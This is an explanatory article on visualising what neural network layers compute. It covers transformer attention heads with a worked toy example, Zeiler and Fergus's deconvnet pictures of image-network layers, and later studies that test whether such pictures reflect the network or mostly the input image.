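# Visualising what transformer attention layers compute, from Zeiler and Fergus to matrix-product views of attention heads

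## What does an attention layer compute, and what in it can be drawn?

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the network computes from those weights and a particular input, so they change with the input. Layer-wise visualisation is any method of showing what one layer of a trained network responds to or computes. Researchers developed much of it on networks that classify photographs and later applied it to language models. Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers are the parts people draw most often.

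A convolutional image network is easier to picture than an attention layer. It slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. At every location, a filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. These sums form a feature map, whose values are large where the image resembles the filter's pattern. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces every negative value with zero, and max pooling shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The next layer runs its own filters over the shrunken maps. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a network whose first layer has 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels and turns a 224-by-224 colour image into 96 maps of 55 by 55. A first-layer filter can be printed as a small picture because its inputs are colours. Deeper filters can't be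 printed this way because their inputs are feature maps, so Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvnet, a reversed network that maps one activation back to a pattern of pixels.

### From tokens to logits

A tokenizer splits a language model's input text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The splits can look odd. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the name "Ralph", which is one token after a space and two ("R" and "alph") otherwise.

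The model looks up a vector for each token in an embedding matrix, W_E. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a list of numbers that the model keeps for each position in the text. Every layer reads from the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding a vector. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the residual stream into logits, one score for each token that could come next. Logits are the logarithms of unnormalised probabilities, although *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes them as the unnormalised probabilities themselves. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results.

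With all its layers removed, a transformer reduces to the product W_U W_E. It then predicts the next token from the current token alone, so at best it can learn which tokens tend to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack", in an example from Elhage and colleagues). To use earlier tokens, the model has to move information between positions. In a standard transformer, only the attention layers do this. The feed-forward (MLP) layers process each position separately.

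### One head, step by step

An attention layer contains several attention heads running in parallel. In *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, the layer stacks the results of all the heads and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own slice of that matrix and adding up the products, which makes it reasonable to study one head at a time.

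The column vector x_i is the residual stream at position i. Vaswani and colleagues use row vectors, so their matrices appear in the opposite order. One head works as follows.

1. At every position it computes three short vectors: a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i.
2. For each pair of positions it takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at j and scales it. The attention score is s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d, where d is the length of the query, also known as the head dimension.
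3. A causal mask sets s_ij to −∞ wherever j comes after i. Otherwise the model could draw on the very text it is supposed to predict.
4. A softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1: A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im). Masked positions get exactly 0. The grid A is the attention pattern, and "position i attends to position j" means only that A_ij is large.
5. The head averages the values using those weights: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
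6. It multiplies by its output matrix, h_i = W_O r_i, and adds h_i to the residual stream at position i.

The division by √d affects what the attention patterns look like. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, a typical score would be around 8 in size, and a softmax over such scores puts nearly all the weight on one position. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this would make the gradients extremely small during training. Dividing by √d brings the typical score back to about 1.

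A head's attention pattern depends only on its queries and keys, while its values and W_O determine what information it moves. Researchers therefore often describe a head by two matrix products, W_QK (W_Q transposed times W_K) and W_OV (W_O times W_V).

### A head small enough to compute by hand

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and the residual stream has three entries. The embeddings are one-hot, with A as (1,0,0), B as (0,1,0) and C as (0,0,1). The head dimension is 1, so queries, keys and values are single numbers and √d is 1. The weights are W_Q = [0,0,2], W_K = [2,0,0] and W_V = [1,0,0], and W_O is the column (0,3,0).

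On the sequence A B C, the last position has query 2, and the three keys are 2, 0 and 0. The scores are therefore 4, 0 and 0. Since exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(0) is 1, the weights are 54.6/56.6, 1/56.6 and 1/56.6, or about 0.965, 0.018 and 0.018. Only A has a non-zero value, so the weighted sum is 0.965, and W_O maps this to about 2.89 in direction B.

| Position | Query | Key | Value | Weight on A, B, C | Written in direction B |
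|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1, masked, masked | 3 |
| 2 (B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, masked | 1.5 |
| 3 (C) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.965, 0.018, 0.018 | 2.89 |

If the unembedding copies the residual stream into the logits, the head raises the probability of B after A B C from 0.21 to 0.83. The head implements the rule "if the current token is C and there was an A earlier, predict B".

That rule doesn't explain the largest output in the table, which is at position 1, where the query is zero and matches nothing. Softmax weights must add up to 1, and position 1 can attend only to itself, so it gives itself a weight of 1. Some newer models loosen this constraint. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes two models with downloadable weights, reports a learned bias in the denominator of every head's softmax, which lets a head attend to nothing. Adding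 1 to the denominators in the toy head would cut the weight at position 1 from 1 to 0.5, but the weight from C to A only from 0.965 to 0.948.

The same model card gives a sense of real sizes. The larger model has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, a residual stream of 2,880 entries and 36 layers with 64 query heads each, which makes 2,304 heads of dimension 64. On a text of 1,000 tokens, a single head that can attend to everything before it has about half a million unmasked weights to draw. (Every other layer restricts its heads to a window of 128 tokens.)

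Those heads also differ slightly from the recipe above, because in gpt-oss 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values. This is called grouped-query attention. It saves memory, as Raschka explains in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*, and each query head still has its own attention pattern. In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Raschka reports that 96 of the 138 model entries in a gallery use grouped-query attention or a close relative, and only 4 use the classic form, in which every head has its own keys and values. In 23 of the entries, recurrent or linear-attention layers replace some of the attention layers. At least some of these replacements, such as the Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen's models, never form a grid of token-to-token weights, so they have no attention pattern to draw.

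### What can be drawn

The most common drawing shows activations on one input, such as the attention pattern shaded as a grid or the vector that a head wrote. Papers often call the entries of the pattern "attention weights", but they are activations, which change with the text, whereas training fixes weights such as W_Q. A drawing of activations can show that, on the input A B C, position 3 put 0.965 of its attention on position 1, but it doesn't show whether the head responded to the token A or to whichever token came first. PyTorch's *Inside the Matrix* (2023), which draws a head of the language model GPT-2 as six matrix multiplications in three dimensions, similarly notes that each head tended to show a characteristic pattern across samples, but that any one picture came from a single text of 256 tokens.

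Statistics over many inputs can settle some of this, depending on what one averages. Across the nine three-token sequences that end in C, averaging by position gives the last token's weights as 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, which looks like a mild bias towards earlier positions. Averaging by token instead makes the rule obvious, because the A's receive 0.97 of the weight in the five sequences that contain one. Both averages are correct, but they describe the head's behaviour over this set of texts, and a different set could give different numbers. For image models, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) similarly averages activation vectors into the cells of a large grid and sizes each cell by how many vectors went into it.

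Weights can be drawn without any input. In the toy head, only C has a non-zero query and only A has a non-zero key, so in every text, the only pair that can get a non-zero score is a C attending to an A. No collection of attention patterns could establish this for all texts, because each pattern comes from a single text.

The toy head is readable only because each coordinate has a name. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) compares a network's weights to the instructions of a compiled program, which are all available but hard to understand until someone works out what each variable stands for. In a transformer, the coordinates themselves are arbitrary, because rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. The split between W_Q and W_K is arbitrary too. The toy head would compute the same scores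 with W_Q = [0,0,4] and W_K = [1,0,0], so a picture of W_Q alone means little.

A weight that applies in every context may still not be useful in any of them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer and multiplied out its matrices to get the direct effect of each token on each possible next token. The largest such weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever the weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. They attribute weights like this to the model squeezing too many connections through a small residual stream. A drawing of weights can therefore show what the network would contribute if a certain pair of tokens came up, but activations are needed to tell whether the pair comes up and whether the network's other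 contributions outweigh it.

### Observing and intervening

None of these drawings involves changing the network. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, treat visualisation as a source of hypotheses about which parts of a network matter for a behaviour. Testing such a hypothesis requires an intervention, which means changing part of the network and measuring the effect on the output. They describe three common ways of replacing an activation: with zeros (zero ablation), its average over a dataset (mean ablation), or its value on a different input (interchange ablation).

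These replacements can give very different results, even on the toy head. At the last position of A B C, the head's output gives B a logit of 2.89. Zero ablation lowers that logit to 0. Mean ablation, which uses the average output over the three positions, lowers it only to 2.46, and that number alone might suggest that the head hardly matters. Swapping in the output from B B C gives 0 again, while swapping in the output from B A C changes nothing, because the head's output does not depend on token order. All these results are correct, but they measure different things. Zero ablation measures the effect of the head's whole output, while mean ablation measures only the effect of its departure from the average. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution among the choices that researchers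 often leave implicit. As a control, it proposes checking how much of the effect any disturbance of the same size in the same place would have produced.

Cirillo and colleagues both observe and intervene on a transformer that classifies sounds from spectrograms, which are images of a sound's frequencies over time. A map of layer 6 highlights the parts of the spectrogram to which that layer is most sensitive, mostly in the middle and high frequencies. To intervene, they ran the model on a recording of rain and replaced the output of one feed-forward module with its output from a run on a recording of a vacuum cleaner. Doing this in the first block raised the vacuum-cleaner logit from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the model's answer. A swap in the second or third block also changed the answer. This result comes from one pair of recordings, so it is weak evidence about sounds in general, but the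 map of layer 6 could not have shown that replacing these outputs changes the answer.

Interventions also have limits as evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If some activations predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily compute it, because an earlier layer might drive both the activations and the refusal. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then they affect refusal under the conditions tested. That doesn't make them *the* refusal mechanism, or show that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt. The paper reserves the word "counterfactual" for a stronger claim, about what the model would have done on one particular prompt had an activation been different. *Interpreting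 Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) uses the word more broadly, applying it to ordinary head removal, because removal shows what would happen without the head, whereas an attention map shows what the model attended to.

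## How did Zeiler and Fergus show what each layer of an image network had learned?

Before 2013, researchers who wanted to see what an image network had learned mostly printed its first-layer filters. These tend to look like small striped patches in networks trained on photographs, where they respond to edges at a particular angle, and like pen strokes in networks trained on handwritten digits. But the first layer can be a poor guide to the rest of the network. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) trained one network whose first-layer filters looked so bad that the researchers might have dismissed it as a poor model of natural images, yet its second layer contained clear edge and grating detectors.

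Erhan and colleagues studied deeper units by generating an image that strongly activates each one, a method they called activation maximisation. They chose this over collecting the images that activate a unit most, because there is no clear rule for how many images to keep or how to work out what they have in common. Often only part of an image causes the activation, and it is hard to tell which part by looking. Activation maximisation starts from random pixels and repeatedly adjusts them slightly in the direction that raises the unit's activation, while holding the image's norm fixed. In symbols, it looks for the x that maximises h(x) subject to ‖x‖ = ρ, where h is the unit's activation and ρ is the average norm of the images in the dataset.

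The search worked surprisingly well on 28-by-28-pixel digits and 12-by-12-pixel photograph patches, where most of nine random starting points led to roughly the same pattern. On 20-by-20-pixel patches, it no longer settled on a single pattern. Zeiler and Fergus also objected that one ideal picture doesn't show a unit's invariances, meaning the changes to an input that leave the unit active. An ideal dog face, for example, wouldn't show whether the unit also responds to dogs in profile.

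### Networks that ran from features to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus took their tool from *Deconvolutional Networks* (Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which presents a method for learning features from photographs without labels. The network represents an image y as a sum of feature maps z_k, each convolved with a learned filter f_k, so that y = Σ_k z_k ∗ f_k. Many sets of feature maps would reproduce the same image, so the method adds a penalty that favours maps with few non-zero entries. Each higher layer represents the feature maps below it in the same way. The network maps features to pixels, so running it is enough to draw a deep filter. The third-layer filters included boxes, gratings and converging lines.

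That network had no pooling. *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning* (Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus, 2011) added max pooling, which discards the location of each value it keeps, so they stored the location in a variable called a switch. Unpooling puts each value back at its stored location and fills the rest of the region with zeros. Reconstructions from layer 3 were sharp with the stored switches, blurry when each value was spread evenly over its region, and jittery when it was always put in the centre.

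This work already used much of the later display method. For each feature map, Zeiler and colleagues found the largest activation across 3,060 training images and projected it down to pixels, and for some maps they showed the 25 largest. Zeiler's thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2014), explains why the group then moved to ordinary convolutional networks. The deconvolutional ones needed too much memory to train on millions of images, and adding labels to their training objective hadn't helped. At about the same time, Krizhevsky and colleagues had great success with a large convolutional network on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The move was easy because the forward pass of one kind of network is the backward pass of the other. By January 2013, in *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zeiler and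 Fergus were using a deconvolutional network to look inside a trained convolutional one.

### From one activation back to pixels

The main study applied this idea to a network much like Krizhevsky's, with five convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and a 1,000-class output layer. The deconvnet reuses the trained network's filters in reverse, so it has no weights of its own to learn.

1. Run an image through the network and record the switches in every pooling layer.
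2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool, using the switches. (Layers without pooling skip this step.)
4. Rectify, by replacing negative values with zero.
5. Apply the transposed filters, which in practice means flipping each filter vertically and horizontally.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, until the result is a pattern of pixels.

For an activation in layer 2, the whole procedure is F₁ᵀ ReLU(U₁ F₂ᵀ ReLU(U₂ a)). Here a is the layer's output with all but one entry set to zero, U₁ and U₂ are the unpooling operations, and F₁ and F₂ are the convolutions written as matrices.

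For example, if a row of five pixels has brightness 0, 1, 4, 6, 6 and a filter subtracts each pixel from the next, the feature map is [1,3,2,0]. Rectifying changes nothing because no entry is negative. Pooling in pairs gives [3,2], with switches that record the second position in the first pair and the first position in the second. Unpooling gives [0,3,2,0], so the 1 cannot be recovered.

To draw only the activation of 3, the deconvnet starts from [3,0] instead and unpools it to [0,3,0,0]. The transposed filter then writes −3 at the second pixel and 3 at the third. The result, [0,−3,3,0,0], is a dark-to-light edge where the brightness jumped from 1 to 4. Had the feature map been [3,1,2,0], the pooled values would have been the same, but the switch would have moved the edge one pixel to the left. The edge therefore gets its shape from the filter and its position from the image.

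In a deep network with thousands of switches, the image contributes a lot to the projection. Zeiler tested this on a small network trained with stochastic pooling, which picks a location in each pooling region at random, favouring larger activations. The projection of a horse photograph kept most of its structure when he drew the locations from the network's own probabilities, but lost almost all of it when he drew them uniformly, especially in the lower layers. A recognisable horse in a deconvnet picture therefore partly reflects where things were in the photograph.

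Zeiler and Fergus point out that their procedure closely resembles backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients. In the example above, the gradient of the chosen activation is [0,−1,1,0,0], and the deconvnet picture is three times that. The two methods differ in deeper layers because they handle rectification differently. Backpropagation blocks the signal wherever a unit was off during the forward pass, while the deconvnet blocks it wherever the signal coming down is negative. If a layer-2 unit has a positive weight on a layer-1 feature map that is zero everywhere in this image, that map contributes nothing to the unit's activation, but the deconvnet still sends a positive signal through it and draws its pattern.

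Zeiler and Fergus tried the forward-pass rule but rejected it because the pictures were much less clear. (Guided backpropagation, a later method, applies both rules.) However, a picture's clarity isn't evidence that it shows what caused the activation. Zeiler and Fergus also acknowledge a more general shortcoming: the method shows a single activation, not the joint activity of a layer.

### What the pictures showed

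For a random selection of feature maps, Zeiler and Fergus found the nine strongest activations across the validation images, which the network had not trained on. They projected each activation separately and printed the projection beside the image patch it came from. This partly solves the problem Erhan and colleagues had with collecting images, because the projection suggests which part of each patch matters, and differences between the nine projections give some idea of the unit's invariances.

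One map in layer 5 shows the benefit. Its nine patches seem to have little in common because they contain different foreground objects, but the projections leave out most of the objects and show the grass behind them. This is only an observation, since Zeiler and Fergus don't report removing the grass from those photographs to see whether the activation fell. The map also fits poorly with a remark in an earlier version of the study, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), that the pictures from the upper layers reconstruct little of the background because it is irrelevant to predicting the class.

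The pictures became more complex from layer to layer. To check whether the layers also became more useful for recognising objects, Zeiler and Fergus froze the network and trained a simple linear classifier on each layer's output. (Researchers later did the same with language models and called it probing.) The table sets the pictures beside the accuracy of these classifiers on two other photograph collections, Caltech-101 (30 training images per class) and Caltech-256 (60 per class).

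| Layer | What the pictures showed | Caltech-101 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edges and patches of colour | 44.8% | 24.6% |
| 2 | Corners and other combinations of edges and colours | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| 3 | Textures, such as mesh and printed text | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| 4 | More class-specific parts, such as dog faces and birds' legs | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | Whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs | 86.2% | 65.6% |
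| 7 | Not drawn | 85.5% | 71.7% |

On Caltech-256, accuracy rose steadily with depth and was highest with all the layers. Zeiler and Fergus describe the results on both datasets this way, but on Caltech-101 the classifier on layer 5 did as well as the one on layer 7. The accuracies still support the general claim that deeper layers make object classes easier to separate. They give much weaker support for the interpretation of any one picture, because a classifier uses a whole layer at once and could do well even if most of the layer's units were impossible to describe.

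The display also shows only the nine images, out of 50,000 in the validation set, that activate each feature map most strongly. A map whose top nine are all dog faces might respond at half strength to many other things.

Zeiler and Fergus used the same projections to follow training, by drawing each map's strongest activation at eight points between epoch 1 and epoch 64 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). The lower layers settled within a few epochs, but the upper layers needed 40 to 50, and they saw this as a reason not to stop training early. Some of the pictures change abruptly because a different image now activates the map most strongly, so a sudden change in the picture doesn't have to mean a sudden change in the weights.

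They also shifted, enlarged and rotated five images and measured how much the activations changed. Small changes to the images had a large effect on layer 1 and a much smaller one on layer 7. The network's output was stable when they shifted or enlarged the image, but not when they rotated it. These measurements don't rely on the deconvnet, so they independently support the idea that the upper layers are more invariant.

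### Covering parts of the image

For their most direct check of the pictures, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and, at each position, recorded the total activation of the strongest layer-5 map and the probability of the correct class. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest map's projection showed the dog's face. Covering the face lowered both the map's activation and the probability of "Pomeranian". When the face was covered and the ball was visible, the network classified the photograph as "tennis ball".

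From results like these, they concluded that the pictures accurately represent the patterns that stimulate each map. The argument is that if covering the drawn region turns the map off, the drawing must have found the right region. That seems fair for the examples they show, but the test only checks location. A plain crop of the dog's face, made without the deconvnet, would have passed equally well. The test doesn't show whether details within the region, such as heavily emphasised eyes and noses, reflect what the map responds to or come from the method. The published version shows three photographs and the earlier one four, which is few for a network with hundreds of maps in each layer.

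In the other two published examples, the strongest layer-5 map responded to a different part of the photograph from the one that most affected the classifier. In a photograph labelled "car wheel", the map responded to text on the car, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In one labelled "Afghan hound", the map responded to human faces, but the probability of the right answer depended mainly on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses many feature maps. Even a perfectly accurate picture of what activated the strongest map might therefore explain little about why the network gave its answer.

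In the earlier version, Zeiler and Fergus also used occlusion to test whether the network matches up parts of different animals, such as the left eyes of two dogs. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each. For photograph i, they computed the change in a layer's activations, ε_i = x_i − x̃_i, where x_i comes from the original photograph and x̃_i from the covered one. They then compared the signs of these changes between every pair of photographs and counted the disagreements. A low count means that covering the part changed the activations in a similar way for all the dogs.

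| Score at | Random region covered | Nose covered | Left eye covered | Right eye covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.067 ± 0.007 |
| Layer 7 | 0.073 ± 0.014 | 0.069 ± 0.011 | 0.068 ± 0.013 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |

At layer 5, covering an eye had a clearly more consistent effect than covering a random region. The result for the nose is less certain because its range overlaps with that for random regions. At layer 7, the effects of covering facial features and random regions were almost equally consistent. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the upper layers may mainly distinguish between breeds, and Zeiler adds that layer 7 is fully connected, so it doesn't keep the spatial layout that layer 5 has.

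This second explanation also raises a doubt about the layer-5 result. Layer 5 stores its activations by location. If the five dogs' faces were in similar places in the photographs, covering all the left eyes would change similar entries whether or not the network treats them as the same part. A control that covered one fixed location in every photograph would have helped separate these possibilities. The test also has only five dogs, and the published version of the paper omits the test.

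### Using the pictures to design a better network

The strongest evidence that the pictures were useful comes from a change to the network's first two layers. When Zeiler and Fergus visualised Krizhevsky's architecture, they saw that its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. The second-layer pictures contained aliasing artefacts, which are false patterns that appear when a network samples an image too sparsely. They blamed the first layer's stride of 4, which moves each filter four pixels at a time, so they reduced the stride to 2 and the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7.

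The new pictures were cleaner, and the network was more accurate. Top-5 error is the share of images whose correct class isn't among the network's five highest-ranked answers. On the validation images, it fell from 18.1% for Zeiler and Fergus's copy of Krizhevsky's network to 16.5% for a single new network. Visualisation also showed a few first-layer filters growing during training until they dominated the rest, so Zeiler and Fergus capped the size of every convolutional filter.

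It's less clear how much of the 1.6-point gain came from the redesigned layers. Zeiler and Fergus also list another difference from Krizhevsky's network: their layers 3 to 5 have dense connections, where Krizhevsky had split them across two processors. The earlier version also reached 16.4% error with the original 11-by-11 filters and stride of 4, by enlarging layers 3 to 5 from 384, 384 and 256 feature maps to 512, 1,024 and 512, which can be tried without any pictures. The published version combined the redesigned first layers with the larger later ones and had an error of 16.0%, so the redesign still seems to have helped, but by less than the 1.6-point gain suggests.

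The gain is also weak evidence that the pictures of deeper units are faithful. Half of the diagnosis came from first-layer filters, which can be viewed without a deconvnet. The other half came from second-layer pictures, which could reveal a sampling problem even if they misrepresented many individual units. The redesign did not depend on whether a layer-4 map really responds to dog faces.

Zeiler and Fergus also tested how much whole layers matter by removing some and training the smaller network from scratch. Removing layers 3 and 4 raised the top-5 error of Krizhevsky's architecture from 18.1% to 22.1%, removing layers 6 and 7 raised it to 22.4%, and removing all four raised it to 50.1%. They concluded that overall depth matters more than any single part. Because they retrained each network, the remaining layers could learn to make up for the missing ones, so these figures don't measure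 what the removed layers did in the original.

Zeiler's entry, Clarifai, won the 2013 ImageNet classification contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) records that Clarifai used the visualisation technique to choose its architectures. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) gives top-5 test errors of 11.7% for Clarifai's combination of several networks and 14.8% for six of Zeiler and Fergus's networks. Neither source compares Clarifai's entry with architectures chosen without the visualisations, so how much they contributed is unknown.

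## Did those pictures show the network, or mostly the image?

Zeiler and Fergus used deconvnet pictures to show what units had learned, but each picture depends on a photograph as well as the trained filters. If most of the detail comes from the photograph, a picture can look convincing and still contain little information about the unit. Between 2013 and 2018, several groups tried to separate the photograph's contribution from the filters', usually by changing the unit or the weights and checking whether the picture changed.

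### Three ways back through a ReLU

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used ordinary backpropagation to find the pixels that matter for a class. If S_c(I) is the network's score for class c on image I, the gradient ∂S_c/∂I measures how much the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. The paper's saliency maps show the size of this gradient at each pixel, using the largest value across the three colour channels. The maps contained enough information to locate objects. Although the network had never trained on bounding boxes, boxes drawn from its maps had a top-5 error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, compared with 29.9% for the winner.

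Simonyan and colleagues also showed that the deconvnet differs from backpropagation only in its ReLU rule. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) then combined the two ReLU rules into a third, called guided backpropagation. Suppose three ReLUs received the values 2, −1 and 3 on the forward pass, and the signals coming back to them are −1, 4 and 5.

| Method | What it blocks | What it passes down |
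|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Units with a negative forward value | (−1, 0, 5) |
| Deconvnet | Negative backward signals | (0, 4, 5) |
| Guided backpropagation | Both | (0, 0, 5) |

The −1 in the first row belongs to a unit that was on and lowered the activation being drawn. The 4 in the second row belongs to a unit that was off, so that unit contributed nothing on this image. Guided backpropagation drops both numbers and keeps only those for units that were on and raised the activation. Its pictures are much cleaner, and people took this as progress. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) compared the methods side by side and concluded that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest view of the features that mattered for the classification.

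Springenberg and colleagues needed a new rule because their network had no max pooling and therefore no switches to record. It shrank its feature maps with convolutions that move two steps at a time. Without switches, the deconvnet gets nothing from the photograph except the size of the chosen activation, so it produces the same pattern for every image. These patterns were clear for the first three layers, but the method failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure for higher layers.

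Their explanation is that a unit in a low layer responds to roughly one pattern, which a single picture can show. A higher unit responds to many different-looking inputs that no single picture can represent, so the method needs a particular photograph to determine which one to show. Guided backpropagation gets this information from the record of which ReLUs were on, instead of from the switches.

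To compare the methods, Springenberg and colleagues added max pooling to the network after training. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Adding the pooling after training may have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, but guided backpropagation also gave cleaner pictures on a network trained with pooling. The sharpness of deconvnet pictures of deep layers therefore seems to depend on information about where things were in one photograph, as Zeiler's experiment with randomly drawn switches had already suggested.

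### Changing the unit but not the photograph

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, tested how much the choice of unit matters. They ran a photograph of a house through Krizhevsky and colleagues' AlexNet and saved the switches, which all three methods use in the backward pass, and the on/off states of the ReLUs, which only the two methods other than the deconvnet use. They then started the backward pass from the most active unit, a different unit chosen at random, or a random positive mixture of all the units in the layer.

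The pictures from these three starting points barely differed, especially in the deeper layers, though they should have differed if they described the unit. This held for the deconvnet, plain gradients and a method close to guided backpropagation. Even the apparent focus of some pictures on one part of the photograph had little to do with what the unit had learned. A convolutional unit receives input from a limited area, so its picture fades towards the edges of that area, and the pictures faded in the same way when Mahendran and Vedaldi used random filters.

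They also estimated how much of the photograph can be recovered from the saved information, by training a second network to reconstruct photographs from the first network's output plus some of this information. The reconstruction error was 36% lower with the switches than with the on/off states, and 15% lower with both than with the switches alone. They compared this to the Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. If you randomise the strengths of the waves but keep their positions, the outlines in the image remain.

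A more practical test used the pictures as a starting point for a standard segmentation program, which separated objects from their backgrounds in 4,276 photographs. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true objects, divided by the total area the two cover together. With AlexNet, plain gradients scored 57.1% and the deconvnet 48.3%. A fixed blob in the middle of the image, which uses no network, scored 46.3%.

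There are two reasons not to dismiss Zeiler and Fergus's pictures entirely. Mahendran and Vedaldi's deconvnet pictures were less sharp than the originals, and they couldn't obtain the original network to find out why. They also point out that Zeiler and Fergus picked the photographs that activated each unit most strongly, so even a picture that mostly redraws the photograph contains some information about the unit. But much of that information comes from the choice of photograph, so a reader could get it from the photographs alone.

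### How random filters can redraw a photograph

A backward pass through a network's weights can reproduce the input, which may seem odd. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why using a small, untrained network with random weights.

For one small patch y of the photograph, guided backpropagation adds up the filters w that responded to the patch (w · y > 0) and that receive a positive signal from above. Random filters point in all directions equally often, so the average of all of them is zero. However, the ones that responded to y all point at least slightly towards y, and the sideways parts cancel. If the weights have standard deviation c, the average is

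E[w · 1(w · y > 0)] = (c / √2π) · y / ‖y‖,

where 1(…) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the patch itself, apart from its scale. With enough filters, guided backpropagation therefore redraws every patch, and so approximately redraws the photograph. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours, about a thousand are enough for a close match.

Plain gradients don't do this, because the filters that responded receive positive and negative signals equally often, and these signals cancel out, leaving noise. The deconvnet lets through only positive signals, but it includes filters that didn't respond to the patch, so the filters' contributions still cancel out. Max pooling changes this because the switches send the signal back to the location with the largest response in each region, and a filter's largest response is usually positive. With pooling, the deconvnet therefore behaves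 much like guided backpropagation.

Experiments on a photograph of a tabby cat matched these predictions. In a network with a single convolutional layer and random weights, only guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat. When Nie and colleagues added max pooling, the deconvnet did too. In VGG-16, a much deeper network, also with random weights, both methods recovered the fine detail of the photograph.

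A trained network's filters are no longer random, and they don't respond to some image patches at all. Those patches are missing from the picture, so Nie and colleagues call the result partial image recovery. Which patches are missing does reflect training. They traced this effect to the convolutional layers by loading trained weights only up to a given layer and leaving the rest random. Each additional stage of trained convolutional layers removed more of the photograph, but using trained instead of random weights in the fully connected layers at the top made almost no difference. Those top layers turn the features into class scores, so a picture that barely depends on their weights can't explain why one class scored higher than another.

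The pictures also hardly changed when Nie and colleagues visualised the score of a different class. In another test, they very slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a "busby", a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures stayed almost the same.

The two studies disagree about plain gradients. Nie and colleagues measured the average distance between gradient maps for two random classes over 10,000 images, and found the maps very sensitive to the choice of class. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared pictures by eye and found that plain gradients highlight the main object whichever class one picks. Both could be right, because gradient maps are noisy, and two noisy maps can differ greatly pixel by pixel while highlighting the same object.

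These results are mostly about class scores and deep layers, so they count more against Zeiler and Fergus's pictures of dogs and keyboards than against those of edges and corners. Springenberg and colleagues got clear patterns from their first three layers without information about where things were in a photograph, which suggests that filters alone can produce such pictures.

### Randomising the weights

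Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a general test. They draw a map for an image using a trained network, replace the top layer's weights with random numbers, and draw the map again. They repeat this layer by layer down the network until all its weights are random. If the map hardly changes, it doesn't depend on what the network learned and is unsuitable for finding faults in that network.

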